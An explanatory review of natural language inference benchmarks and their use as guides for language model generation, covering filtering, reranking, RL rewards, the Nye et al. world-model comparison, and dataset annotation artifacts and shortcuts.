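# Natural language inference as a guide for language model outputs: what the benchmarks measure and what they leave out

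## What natural language inference is and how it can steer a language model

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging how one text, the premise, relates to another, the hypothesis. A person or program labels the pair "entailment" if the premise supports the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" if it does neither. Researchers built the task to test how well computers understand language. Since at least 2018, some researchers have also used programs trained on NLI to control the output of language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Using NLI for control depends on many more assumptions than using it as a test.

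### One premise, three hypotheses

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave crowd workers instructions with an example whose premise was the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The example included one sample hypothesis for each label.

- **Entailment:** "There are animals outdoors." Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors.
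- **Neutral:** "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but the caption settles neither.
- **Contradiction:** "The pets are sitting on a couch." The same dogs can't run and sit at once.

Direction matters. Swap the first pair around and the label changes to neutral, since animals outdoors could be cows.

NLI has always used a looser standard than strict logic, in which one sentence entails another when there is no possible situation where the first is true and the second false. The looser standard goes back to a contest run by PASCAL, a European research network. In the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the organisers Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini count a hypothesis as entailed if a reader could infer it from the text "as would typically be interpreted by people". In the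 call for the second PASCAL challenge, the test was whether a human reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Both versions assume ordinary background knowledge.

In one of the organisers' examples, the text mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The text doesn't strictly rule out that he was wounded that May and died in 1994, but the organisers label the pair true because the inference is very probable. Such a label depends on what else the reader knows. A sentence about the cardinal's months in hospital would weaken or remove the inference, whereas a logical entailment holds whatever is added to the text.

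Whether a premise and a hypothesis contradict each other can depend on whether the reader assumes they describe the same event. If a boat sinks in the Pacific in the premise and a boat sinks in the Atlantic in the hypothesis, both can be true of different boats, so they conflict only under that assumption. Bowman and colleagues saw a problem with either choice. Without the assumption, almost nothing except a sweeping universal claim contradicts anything, but with it, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts one about somebody's lunch. They solved this by tying both sentences of a pair to a single scene, which is why the sentence about the couch contradicts the one about the field. This works well for captions, but the sentences of a story may not share a scene, since each usually moves on to a new moment.

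### The benchmarks and the hope behind them

The first PASCAL challenge had 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing, each labeled true or false. The series introduced a three-label version in 2008 and ran until 2011, according to a survey by AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025). In 2015, Bowman and colleagues released the Stanford corpus, SNLI, with about 570,000 pairs, nearly all built on photo captions. Captions contain little about time, belief or possibility, so for MNLI, Williams, Nangia and Bowman collected 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including government reports, fiction and telephone calls (*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, 2017, formally published in 2018). For ANLI, Nie, Williams and colleagues had people write hypotheses to fool a live model until it got one wrong or they ran out of tries (*Adversarial NLI*, 2019, formally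 published in 2020). Other people then checked the labels on the model's mistakes. The team did this for three rounds, with a stronger model each time.

Researchers put so much effort into NLI because they hoped it could stand in for language understanding in general. The PASCAL organisers pointed out that question answering, summarization and the evaluation of machine translation all need a way to tell when one wording implies another. They imagined entailment "engines" that any of these applications could use. Williams and colleagues argued that NLI also isolates understanding. A translation system has to understand a sentence and also produce a good one in another language, so it's hard to tell which step caused a failure. An NLI system just picks one of three labels, so its only difficult job is to represent what the sentences mean. If that's right, an NLI score measures understanding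 with about as little interference from other skills as possible.

The 2005 organisers were more careful than some of their successors. They warned that results on their data would not directly predict performance in any particular application, because they had chosen the pairs by hand, balanced true and false cases, and favoured non-trivial ones.

### Benchmark, model and guide

People often write "NLI" for three different things.

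An NLI benchmark is a fixed set of labelled pairs. A model's score is usually the percentage of pairs on which its label matches the human one.

An NLI model is a program, usually trained on benchmark data, that takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns three probabilities that add up to one. It does this for any two strings of text, even pairs that look nothing like its training data, and it has no fourth output to indicate that the comparison makes no sense.

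A guide is a scorer used to change what a language model outputs. To use an NLI model as a guide, developers must at least choose which label to reward and what counts as the premise, and no benchmark makes these choices for them. The choice of premise varies a lot. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) use a whole news article as the premise and a whole summary as the hypothesis. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) give a chatbot an assigned character and compare each possible reply with each sentence of the character description. In *For Generated Text, Is NLI-Neutral Text the Best Text?*, Mersinias and Mahowald (2023) test each new sentence against every sentence before it, one at a time. Two of these systems could use the same NLI model, with the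 same benchmark score, and still favor different outputs.

### Three ways to steer, on one example

Suppose a language model is continuing a story that opens with the two dogs in the field, and it has proposed the three sentences above as candidates for the next line. The numbers here are invented for illustration. The last column is the language model's own score for each candidate, which is highest for the sentence about the couch.

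| Candidate | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. There are animals outdoors. | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 3.0 |
| B. Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 4.0 |
| C. The pets are sitting on a couch. | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 5.0 |

**Filter and resample.** The guide checks one candidate at a time against a rule, and the language model tries again whenever a candidate fails. Nye, Tessler and colleagues (2021) used such a rule as a baseline for their own system in *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. They rejected any candidate with a contradiction probability above 0.9 and drew at most ten samples per sentence. This rule rejects C but accepts both A and B, so whichever of those two the language model produces first goes into the story.

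The rule can also target another label. Mersinias and Mahowald have a version that accepts only sentences with a neutral probability above 0.85, which here means only B. Their entailment version requires only that entailment be more probable than contradiction, so a sentence can pass without being close to entailment. A passes easily, but B also passes, at 0.06 against 0.04, although the NLI model gives B a 90% probability of being neutral. They did not set a stricter threshold because most pairs of ordinary sentences come out neutral, and a strict threshold for contradiction, for instance, would rarely have accepted anything.

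In **reranking**, the language model produces several candidates and the guide keeps the best one. Nye and colleagues also had a version that takes ten candidates and keeps the one with the highest entailment probability. On the example, it selects A, which gives the reader no new information.

Welleck and colleagues combine the guide with the language model's own ranking. They lower a candidate's score only if the NLI model labels it a contradiction:

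new score = old score − λ × (top score − *k*-th score) × confidence in the contradiction

With λ set to 1 and *k* to 3, candidate C loses 1 × (5.0 − 3.0) × 0.95 = 1.9 points and drops to 3.1. A and B keep their scores, so B now ranks first with 4.0, followed by C and then A. Here, reranking by entailment and reranking against contradiction choose different sentences from the same probabilities.

**Reward in training.** Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, unlike filtering and reranking. The model writes something, the guide scores it, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more likely. Roit and colleagues use the logarithm of the entailment probability as the reward, given once at the end of each summary. Applied to single sentences, this reward is about −0.05 for A, −2.81 for B and −4.61 for C, so over many updates the model becomes more likely to write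 sentences like A.

They don't let it drift freely. The full reward for each token (a word or part of one) is

(1 − α) × entailment reward + α × log(π₀ / π)

where π₀ is the probability that the original summarization model gives the token and π is the probability that the model in training gives it. The second term turns negative when the new model is much keener on a token than the old one was. In the two main versions they trained, α was 0.1 and 0.2.

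How heavily a neutral sentence is penalized depends on the formula. Under the log reward, the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C, so a sentence loses more by failing to follow from the premise than by going on to contradict it. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) uses a different formula, for systems that look up documents before they answer. It weights each of the three probabilities, with a severe penalty for contradiction, then takes each sentence's best score over the retrieved snippets and averages these scores over the answer. The result guides a search through possible answers. With illustrative weights of 1 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −5 for contradiction, A gets 0.90, B gets −0.14 and C gets −4.74, so B is close to A and C is far below both.

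A simpler reward is currently common. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, describe it as the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported by the retrieved passages. The checker is closely related to an NLI model, but it gives a single probability of support instead of three labels. If the opening line were the passage and the three candidates were the sentences of the answer, the reward would be one third, with B and C both counted as unsupported.

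The methods also differ in how much they can change the output. A reranker can only pick from sentences the language model has already generated, ten in the case above. Training can go on for thousands of updates and lead the model to write text it would almost never have produced before.

### What the method takes for granted

Put together, the case for steering a language model with an NLI model runs through six assumptions.

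1. **A high benchmark score means good judgment of inference.** Nie and colleagues built ANLI partly because they doubted this, given evidence that models exploit statistical patterns in the datasets.

2. **That judgment carries over to generated text.** Benchmark pairs are unusual objects, because somebody wrote each hypothesis with its premise in view. Mersinias and Mahowald point to a neutral pair from MNLI in which both sentences are about students benefiting from a donor's generosity. Even "neutral" there means closely related. Two sentences from a generated story may have no such tie.

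3. **It detects inconsistency.** A set of statements is consistent if all of them can be true together. Welleck and colleagues reduce this to NLI by assuming that any contradiction sits inside a single pair of sentences, and they are open about leaving out everything that takes three or more to express.

4. **Consistency is most of coherence.** A coherent text has sentences that connect and stay relevant, on top of not conflicting. A list of unrelated true facts is perfectly consistent.

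5. **Coherence, or support by a source, is most of what users want.** Support by a source means that a given document states or implies the claim. Roit and colleagues note that a good summary should also be coherent and contain the relevant information, and that entailment alone may not capture either.

6. **Selecting by the score improves the outputs.** This is a claim about what happens under pressure. An NLI model can be right about nearly all ordinary text and still be a poor guide, since a search for high scores also turns up the cases where the model is wrong or where the score is cheap to earn. Roit and colleagues name two cheap routes in advance, copying from the source and leaving out detail.

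Not every application needs all six assumptions. Someone who scores a summary against its article can skip the ones about inconsistency and coherence, provided that the reader wants to know whether the article supports the summary and the score stays reliable when used to select outputs. Mersinias and Mahowald deliberately drop the second assumption. They say that an entailment label on generated text shouldn't be read as it would be in MNLI, and they treat it as a property of the text that may be useful for choosing between sentences. This is a legitimate way to build a filter, and it might work. But it would work for some reason other than good judgment of inference, so there would be little reason to expect a model that scores better on MNLI or ANLI to be a better guide.

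## The claim that inference tasks cover only a fraction of uses, and the experiment behind it

Mersinias and Mahowald (2023), who use NLI to steer language models, write that NLI tasks "capture only a fraction of the possible real-world use cases" for guiding generation, and they suggest that future work try other tasks. The claim appears in the Limitations section of *Keep it Neutral*, a version of their paper under another title. In the sentence just before it, they write more vaguely that "there is much the NLI task does not capture", citing Nye and colleagues (2021), whose NLI filter and reranker served as baselines.

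Nye and colleagues are cited for this claim, but they never argue that NLI covers only a small share of what people want from language models, and they don't mention NLI in their abstract. They built a different kind of guide and compared it with an NLI model, which did badly. Whether this result supports the claim depends on why the NLI model did badly.

This system partly inspired Mersinias and Mahowald. They turned to NLI because rich models of the world are hard to build, whereas NLI models are plentiful. In effect, they looked for a better way to use the component that had lost the 2021 comparison.

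### A language model with a rule book

Nye and colleagues start from a theory in psychology that divides human thinking into a fast, intuitive "System 1" and a slow, deliberate "System 2". They thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, resembled System 1 working alone. One illustration they use is a well-known trick question in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. GPT-3 said the ball cost 10 cents, as most people do in a hurry, but the right answer is 5 cents. When the researchers raised the total to $1.20, GPT-3 answered 20 cents.

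They therefore added a separate checking step. Their system writes a story one sentence at a time, as follows.

1. A language model proposes the next sentence.
2. GPT-3 translates the sentence into a short formal fact, after seeing a few worked examples. "Mary grabbed the football there" becomes pickup(Mary, football).
3. A small world model, meaning an explicit record of the facts so far plus some rules, accepts or rejects the new fact. If it rejects the fact, the language model tries again.

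The main example is in the style of bAbI, a collection of 20 artificial question-answering tasks. In it, Daniel goes to the garden, Mary travels to the office, and Daniel grabs the apple. The record now has Daniel in the garden, Mary in the office and the apple in Daniel's hands. Suppose the language model proposes "Daniel went to the patio." This becomes go(Daniel, patio), which breaks no rule, so the program moves Daniel and the apple to the patio. If the model instead proposes "Mary dropped the apple there", this becomes drop(Mary, apple), and the program rejects the sentence because Daniel is holding the apple.

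The bAbI world model takes fewer than 200 lines of code. Its rules are that no person or object can be in two places at once, only one person can hold an object, nobody can pick up an object from another room, and nobody can go to a room they are already in. The last rule is more a convention of bAbI than a requirement of logic. In one story that GPT-3 wrote without help, John goes to the bedroom twice, with no mention of him leaving in between. A human reader would assume that he had left, but the rule forbids the second trip. When the researchers generated 50 stories with the world model, it rejected 53.1% of the proposed sentences, some of which were probably acceptable English.

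### Two hundred questions about where things are

The first comparison with NLI used questions instead of stories. In bAbI's second task, each story ends with a question such as "Where is the apple?", and the answer depends on who took the apple and where that person went afterwards. Nye and colleagues tried three methods on 200 of these questions.

GPT-3 alone answered 58 of the 200 questions correctly (29.0%). Reranking ten of its answers to each question by entailment raised that to 65 (32.5%). The NLI model used for reranking was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, trained on MNLI. Translating the story into facts and using the world model produced correct answers to all 200 questions.

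Picking the answer with the highest entailment score is a reasonable rule here, though it would be a strange way to continue a story, because the right answer follows from the text and a model that judges inference well should be able to identify it. The seven extra correct answers could easily be luck, since the standard error of a score near 30% on 200 questions is about three percentage points.

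Still, the score doesn't show how badly the NLI model judged, because it also depends on how often the right answer was among the ten:

accuracy = share of questions with a right candidate × share of those where the guide picks it

Nye and colleagues don't report how many questions had a right answer among the ten candidates. If 40% did, the NLI model found the right answer for about four in five of those questions, which is respectable, but if 95% did, it found the right answer for about one in three. The higher figure seems likelier because the stories have only a handful of rooms to guess from, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm it.

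To get the 100%, GPT-3 translated each sentence and then the question, and the program looked up where the object was. The world model did not judge any candidate answers from GPT-3, so the comparison is between choosing from a list and working out the answer directly. The result shows that GPT-3 could translate very simple sentences without error, which is useful to know but has little bearing on NLI.

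### Family stories and eighty readers

The second experiment is much better evidence, because both guides did the same job. It used CLUTRR, a dataset of short stories that crowd workers wrote about families. GPT-3 often returned nothing when asked to continue the stories, so the researchers trained a smaller language model, BART, on CLUTRR and used it to propose the sentences. GPT-3 still did the translating. The world model was now a list of kinship rules, which a solver used to check whether a set of statements could all be true together.

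In one trial, Marie and her husband Robert like to go fishing, but Marie's son Allan doesn't come because he hates it. One possible next sentence was "Allan and his uncle Robert went to the park." This sentence fails because, under the rules, a spouse's child is also one's own child, which makes Robert Allan's parent, and a parent can't also be the child's uncle. In the other option, Allan went to Disney World with his aunt Beverly, which breaks no rule.

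The NLI guide was the filter with the 0.9 cutoff for contradiction, and the world model got the same ten attempts per sentence.

Nye and colleagues recruited 101 people online and excluded 21 who failed the checks or rushed, leaving 80. Each participant saw sentences from only one of the two guides, with openings either taken from the dataset or mostly generated by the system. On each trial, they read an opening and chose which of two continuations made more sense. One was a sentence the guide had rejected, and the other was the first replacement it accepted.

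The table sets the readers' choices beside figures from the paper's appendix on how often each guide objected.

| Guide | Opening | Unguided lines the guide rejects | Guided stories that pass the guide's own check | Readers who prefer the accepted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | From dataset | 17.2% | 96.1% | 84% |
| World model | From system | 28.1% | 93.5% | 79% |
| NLI model | From dataset | 17.1% | 100% | 51% |
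| NLI model | From system | 26.7% | 94.8% | 58% |

The two guides were almost equally strict, and nearly every story eventually passed its check. By its own measure, the NLI guide was slightly more successful, but readers showed little preference among its sentences. The 95% confidence intervals for the NLI results run from 40% to 64% and from 48% to 68%, so both include 50%, the level expected by chance, while the intervals for the world model start at 77%.

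The NLI model rejected about as many sentences as the world model did, so it wasn't too lenient, but the sentences it rejected were hardly worse than the ones it accepted. The threshold was 0.9, so the rejected sentences were the contradictions it predicted with the most confidence. The 58% figure is consistent with a modest benefit, but one much smaller than the world model's.

The perfect score in the fourth column shows the risk of using a guide to evaluate its own results. If the system keeps resampling until a sentence passes, nearly every story will pass, whether or not the check measures anything. A developer who looked only at that column would conclude that the NLI filter had removed every error.

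Nye and colleagues don't analyse why the NLI model rejected the sentences it did. One possible cause is the single-scene assumption that MNLI inherits from SNLI. It may make a story that moves from a fishing trip to a park look contradictory. This is a guess, and testing it would require checking the rejected sentences by hand.

The 84% and 79% apply only to sentences where the guide had flagged a problem, because the researchers showed people only those sentences to make the differences as large as possible. The guide changes nothing on most lines. If readers had compared every line, and picked at random when the two versions were identical, the preference for the world model would have been roughly 56% to 58%. That would still be a real improvement, since one impossible detail can spoil a story.

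### Two meanings of "a fraction"

The claim that NLI captures only a fraction of use cases can mean two things. It can mean that NLI models miss a lot even when logical consistency is all that matters, which would be a reason to build better NLI models. It can also mean that most of what people want from a language model has little to do with entailment, so even a flawless NLI model would rarely help. That would be a reason to look for another task.

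Mersinias and Mahowald write about use cases and propose trying other tasks, so their wording concerns scope, while the experiment they cite concerns judgment.

NLI should work well on family stories. Saying that Robert is Allan's uncle contradicts the opening on any ordinary reading, and a person labelling the pair would probably mark it as a contradiction. The world model did well by catching errors of exactly this kind. If anything, the experiment shows that catching contradictions helped a great deal in these stories, and that this particular NLI model was poor at it. It is therefore odd evidence for the view that inference is too narrow a task.

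The world model covered far less than the NLI model. It tracked no relationships outside the family, so a sentence saying that Mark was Mary's friend added nothing to its record. It also had no rules about fishing, parks or hating things. The NLI model could score any pair of sentences and still performed worse, so breadth can't explain the world model's advantage.

The paper's third experiment, which used no NLI model, comes closest to addressing the scope question. A program turned instructions such as "walk to the big square" into a series of moves on a grid. The researchers had it predict the target location as well, and accepted only moves that passed through that location. With 5,000 training examples, accuracy on the development set rose from 71.7% to 83.3%. An off-the-shelf NLI model would not have suited this check, because a list of turns and steps is not a hypothesis that a premise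 could entail. The experiment is one example of a useful check outside the scope of NLI, but it doesn't show how common such cases are.

To test the scope reading, someone would need to sample what people ask language models to do and work out how often a perfect entailment label would separate good outputs from bad ones. Neither team did this. "Only a fraction" may well be true, but *Keep it Neutral* states it as an opinion and gives no number to support it.

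### How far the 2021 result carries

Even as evidence about judgment, the experiment is narrow. It compared one off-the-shelf NLI model with rules that the researchers had written specifically for the test stories. The comparison was fair in one sense, because they wanted a method that needed no extra training. But someone had spent hours working out the kinship rules in the world model, and nobody put comparable effort into adapting the NLI model.

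Nye and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that earlier researchers had trained rerankers on entailment and contradiction data from the target domain. They set this option aside because it requires collecting that data. They cite Welleck and colleagues, who trained an NLI model on dialogue and found that it made a chatbot more consistent. So the failure in the family stories doesn't hold for all NLI models used as guides.

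A study from the same year helps show how much of the problem was the lack of preparation. In *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021) used a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI to check answers to questions. The model scored 90.2% on held-out MNLI pairs. It also did decently on a reading test that it had seen no data from, which includes questions that can't be answered from the passage. It rejected 78.5% of the answers to those questions and accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to the rest.

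Chen and colleagues ranked answers across five datasets by entailment probability alone, and models trained only on NLI-style data did poorly. After training pairs made from question-answering data were added, the NLI model ranked answers about as well as the answering system's own confidence did. Combining the two signals worked better still. On the 20% of questions where the combined system was most confident, it scored 87.1 on F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer, compared with 81.6 for the answering system alone.

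The wording of the inputs also mattered. Chen and colleagues improved their results by turning each question and answer into a statement, and by rewriting the source sentence so that it made sense by itself. Nye and colleagues describe no such preparation for their bAbI questions, where the NLI model was given an entire story as its premise. That format may partly explain the model's failure there.

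Keeping a record of the story's events may matter more than which judge compares the sentences. *FACTTRACK* (2024) describes a system that finds contradictions in story outlines, using an NLI model by default. The system first splits each event into separate facts and works out the stretch of the story over which each fact holds. Both steps were critical to performance in its tests. An NLI model has no built-in way to track when each fact holds, so a separate step has to establish, for example, that Daniel had the apple at noon and Mary had it by evening.

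The world model also has serious limits, which Nye and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend it where a few critical constraints can be specified, such as family relations or a team's schedule. They expect it to be less useful for poetry, or for tasks with many constraints, since a person has to write each rule. The translation step may also fail on more complicated language. They warn that some constraints may be cultural rather than logical, and could do harm if misapplied. The kinship rules already have this problem. They would reject the plot of *Hamlet*, in which Hamlet's uncle Claudius marries Hamlet's mother, because they would count Claudius as Hamlet's parent and don't allow a parent to be an uncle.

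In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) object that code written by hand for one task can't easily be reused for the next. They keep the translation of text into facts but replace the code with modules of logical rules that several tasks can share, such as one for positions in space. Someone still has to write the modules, but not from scratch for each task.

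Nye and colleagues propose future work that makes their paper a weaker case against NLI. They suggest training a neural network to detect contradictions, using the sentences that the world model accepts and rejects. They hoped this network would eventually catch subtler problems than the hand-written rules could. Such a network would be close to an NLI model trained for the job, so they evidently thought training might fix the weakness.

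These scores are now out of date. GPT-3 alone had scored 29.0% on the same bAbI task, but Yang and colleagues found that a later version scored 60.8% after seeing a few examples, 72.2% when it wrote out its reasoning, and 100% with logical rules. Specialised networks trained on 10,000 examples were already at or near 100%, so the task was hard only for general models. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could keep track of changing situations, especially when they reasoned in writing, whereas the previous generation often lost track after a number of steps.

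Checking reasoning against explicit rules still helps some newer models. Chen and Ma (2026), in *Reason Popper-ly*, tested models on CLUTRR's original task, naming how two family members are related. Their program checks each step of a model's written reasoning against a table of how relations combine, corrects wrong steps and lets the model continue. The program learned the table from examples, and the researchers filled any gaps using CLUTRR's rules. On the longest chains, of eight to ten relations, this raised GPT-5.4's score from 59.9% to 75.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 56.9% to 71.4%.

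Chen and Ma also tried something closer to the 2021 design, where the model only extracts the facts and a program does all the reasoning. This scored 69.5% with GPT-5.4 and 66.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, because extraction errors accumulate as stories get longer. The rules may now be easier to get right than the extraction. Models can also do well without outside rules. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports that frontier reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, score higher on CLUTRR than the paper's own rule-learning system. Hand-written rules combined with GPT-4o also score higher than that system.

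Neither Yang and colleagues nor Chen and Ma put an NLI model back into the comparison. A current one might do far better on the family stories than RoBERTa did in 2021. That would suggest that NLI models have become better at judging inferences, but it would not settle what fraction of uses inference tasks cover.

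## What a high score on an inference benchmark shows

Chen, Choi and Durrett checked answers with a RoBERTa model that scored 90.2% on MNLI, yet models trained only on data of this kind ranked answers poorly. Whether such a score shows good judgment of inference depends on what the annotators had in mind when they chose the labels, and on whether a model could predict the labels by some easier method than judging inference.

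### What the three labels mean

SNLI workers were told to write one caption that is definitely true of a photo, one that might be true and one that is definitely false. *Reverse-engineering NLI* (Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) gives three ways to express these instructions in logic. In the table, *a* is the premise and *b* is the hypothesis.

| Reading | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
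|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | *a* is false or *b* is true | *a* is false or *b* is false | Neither of these |
| Strict conditional | *b* is true in every possible situation where *a* is true | *b* is false in every possible situation where *a* is true | *b* is true in some of these situations and false in others |
| Existential import | As above, and *a* is possible | As above, and *a* is possible | Everything else |

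The material conditional, the "if" of elementary logic, doesn't work because it would leave no neutral pairs. A pair would fail to be an entailment only when *a* is true and *b* is false, and would fail to be a contradiction only when both are true. A neutral pair would have to meet both conditions, which is impossible.

The strict conditional and existential import differ only over impossible sentences. For example, "The triangle has four sides" is not true in any situation, so under the strict conditional, it both entails and contradicts every other sentence when used as a premise. Under existential import, it is neutral towards all of them.

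Blanck and colleagues expected existential import to fit SNLI best, since captions of real photos describe something possible. To test this, they trained a RoBERTa-based model on SNLI, with some pairs replaced by ones a language model had written. They then reversed and recombined pairs that the model had labelled correctly. If *a* contradicts *b*, the strict reading requires *b* to contradict *a* as well, while existential import requires only that *b* does not entail *a*. The model labelled 79.5% of 3,023 reversed contradictions "contradiction", 20.1% "neutral" and 0.4% "entailment", so its labels fit the strict reading 79.5% of the time and existential import 99.6% of the time.

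This comparison makes existential import look better than it should, because that reading allows two of the three labels here. It predicts "neutral" only where *b* describes something impossible, and most SNLI hypotheses describe something possible, such as a pet sitting on a couch. Where *b* is possible, both readings require the label "contradiction", so most of the "neutral" answers count against both.

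A check by hand suggests another cause. Among 50 reversed pairs that the model labelled neutral, 25 had a phrase like "the man" in the first sentence and "a man" in the second. Only 8 of the 50 pairs that it still labelled contradictions had this pattern. With the phrases in that order, it is less clear that both sentences are about the same man. Blanck and colleagues accept that they can't yet fully separate the two readings. Existential import still fits best, but mainly because of where the captions come from.

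A model trained on SNLI is therefore trained on almost no premises that contradict themselves. If a guide's premise is the whole story so far, that premise will contradict itself as soon as the language model writes a sentence that contradicts an earlier one.

### One man at one moment

"A man is sleeping" and "A man is running" can both be true if they are about different men. In SNLI, they would count as a contradiction, because both sentences have to describe the same scene, and so the same man at the same moment. In a similar example from the development set, the premise is about a man inspecting a uniform, the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping," and all five annotators chose contradiction.

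In a story, either sentence can follow the other. A man is sleeping, an alarm goes off, and he is running.

*On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "reference determinacy" for the assumption that two sentences describe the same scene. One of its SNLI examples pairs a sentence about a race car starting up in front of a crowd with one about a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators labelled the pair a contradiction, but without the assumption it would probably be neutral.

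Williams and colleagues expected the assumption to cause trouble when they moved beyond captions for MNLI, because they doubted that untrained workers could follow rules about it. After some trial and error with the prompts, their annotators agreed with one another about as much as SNLI's had. But a model can learn a convention that people apply so consistently, and it will then apply the convention to texts where it doesn't hold.

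To measure the effect, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues took claims from two fact-checking datasets, retrieved Wikipedia passages for them and ran an NLI model on pairs of claims and retrieved sentences. They labelled 1,143 pairs in which the model had predicted entailment or contradiction although the sentence came from the wrong page. They judged 905 of these pairs neutral and only 66 contradictory. In one pair that the model had classified as a contradiction, the claim said that Wales has a large region rich in coal, and the sentence reported possible deposits of rare-earth elements in an unnamed place.

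They used these pairs to test T5, another language model, after training it on different NLI datasets. When trained on MNLI, T5 found 94% of the real contradictions, but only 11% of the pairs it labeled as contradictions were correct. That share was 8% with SNLI and 19% with ANLI. It was 37% for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a general language model given eight examples in its prompt.

These figures overstate the errors to expect in ordinary use, because one NLI model had already given a suspicious answer for every pair in the test. A further experiment provides evidence that the convention is to blame. The researchers removed training examples of entailment and contradiction whose two sentences shared very few words, since those labels probably depended on assuming that both sentences described the same scene. A model trained on the remaining data from five datasets recognised 69% of the neutral pairs,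 up from 54%. Its precision on contradictions improved less, from 16% to 20%, so either many such examples remained in the training data or the convention explains only some of the errors.

### Guessing the label without understanding the pair

The workers who wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MNLI had to produce three for every premise, and they fell into habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, and 53.9% and 52.3% of MNLI's two test sets. Always guessing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

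The classifier could do this because certain words predicted the label. Entailed hypotheses tended to be short and general, with words like "animal", "outdoors" and "instrument". Neutral ones tended to add a reason or a detail, with words like "because", "tall" and "sad". Contradictions tended to use "nobody" and "no", or to mention cats, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Some of these patterns may come from the instructions, whose example about the two dogs includes both "animals outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

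"Sleeping" is another of these words, since it rules out almost anything else a person in a photo might be doing. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) found that 84% of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" in part of SNLI were contradictions. A model could therefore reject "A man is sleeping" as the next line of a story without considering the line before.

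Gururangan and colleagues then retested three leading NLI models. The best scored 86.5% on all of SNLI but 72.7% on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. On MNLI's main test set, the score fell from 77.0% to 64.1%. The models were clearly using the premise as well, because a model using only the same clues as the classifier would have scored close to zero on those harder pairs. The clues also don't make any label wrong, since a dog is an animal and an NLI model should be able to infer that.

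Other shortcuts use both sentences but not the way their words fit together. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test set called HANS to detect three of them.

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| All the words appear in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| The words appear in an unbroken run | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
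| The words form a complete clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

In MNLI's training data, assuming entailment whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first gives the right answer 2,158 times and the wrong answer 261 times, so training does little to push a model beyond this shortcut. McCoy and colleagues tested four models that did well on MNLI. The models were almost always right on examples where a shortcut of this kind gave the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% where it gave the wrong one. Random guessing would have scored 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

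BERT does well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the training data. Adding examples like those in HANS to that data made the failures less severe. A guide with this weakness would be worst at catching errors that reuse the source's own words, such as a summary that reverses who paid whom.

### Whether newer data removed the shortcuts

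ANLI made it much harder to guess the label from the hypothesis alone. A RoBERTa model trained on ANLI scored 42.6% and 41.5% on the second and third rounds when it saw only hypotheses, still above the 33% expected from random guessing. With the premises included, it scored just 43.3% and 43.0%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the test pairs were too hard for the best models of the time to gain much from reading the premise. The difficulty was partly deliberate, since people had written the pairs to defeat such models.

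Data written by language models can contain stronger clues to the label than data written by people. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on the human-written pairs. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in a training set with roughly 45,000 contradictions. Checking the labels by hand would not have revealed the problem, because in a sample they reviewed, the researchers agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's.

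A higher score can be weaker evidence that a model uses the premise. Blanck and colleagues trained a model that scored 91.2 on SNLI and 98.0 on pairs written by Llama 3.3 (both are F1, averaged over the three labels). A version that saw only the hypotheses scored 21.3 points lower on SNLI but only 7.7 points lower on the Llama pairs.

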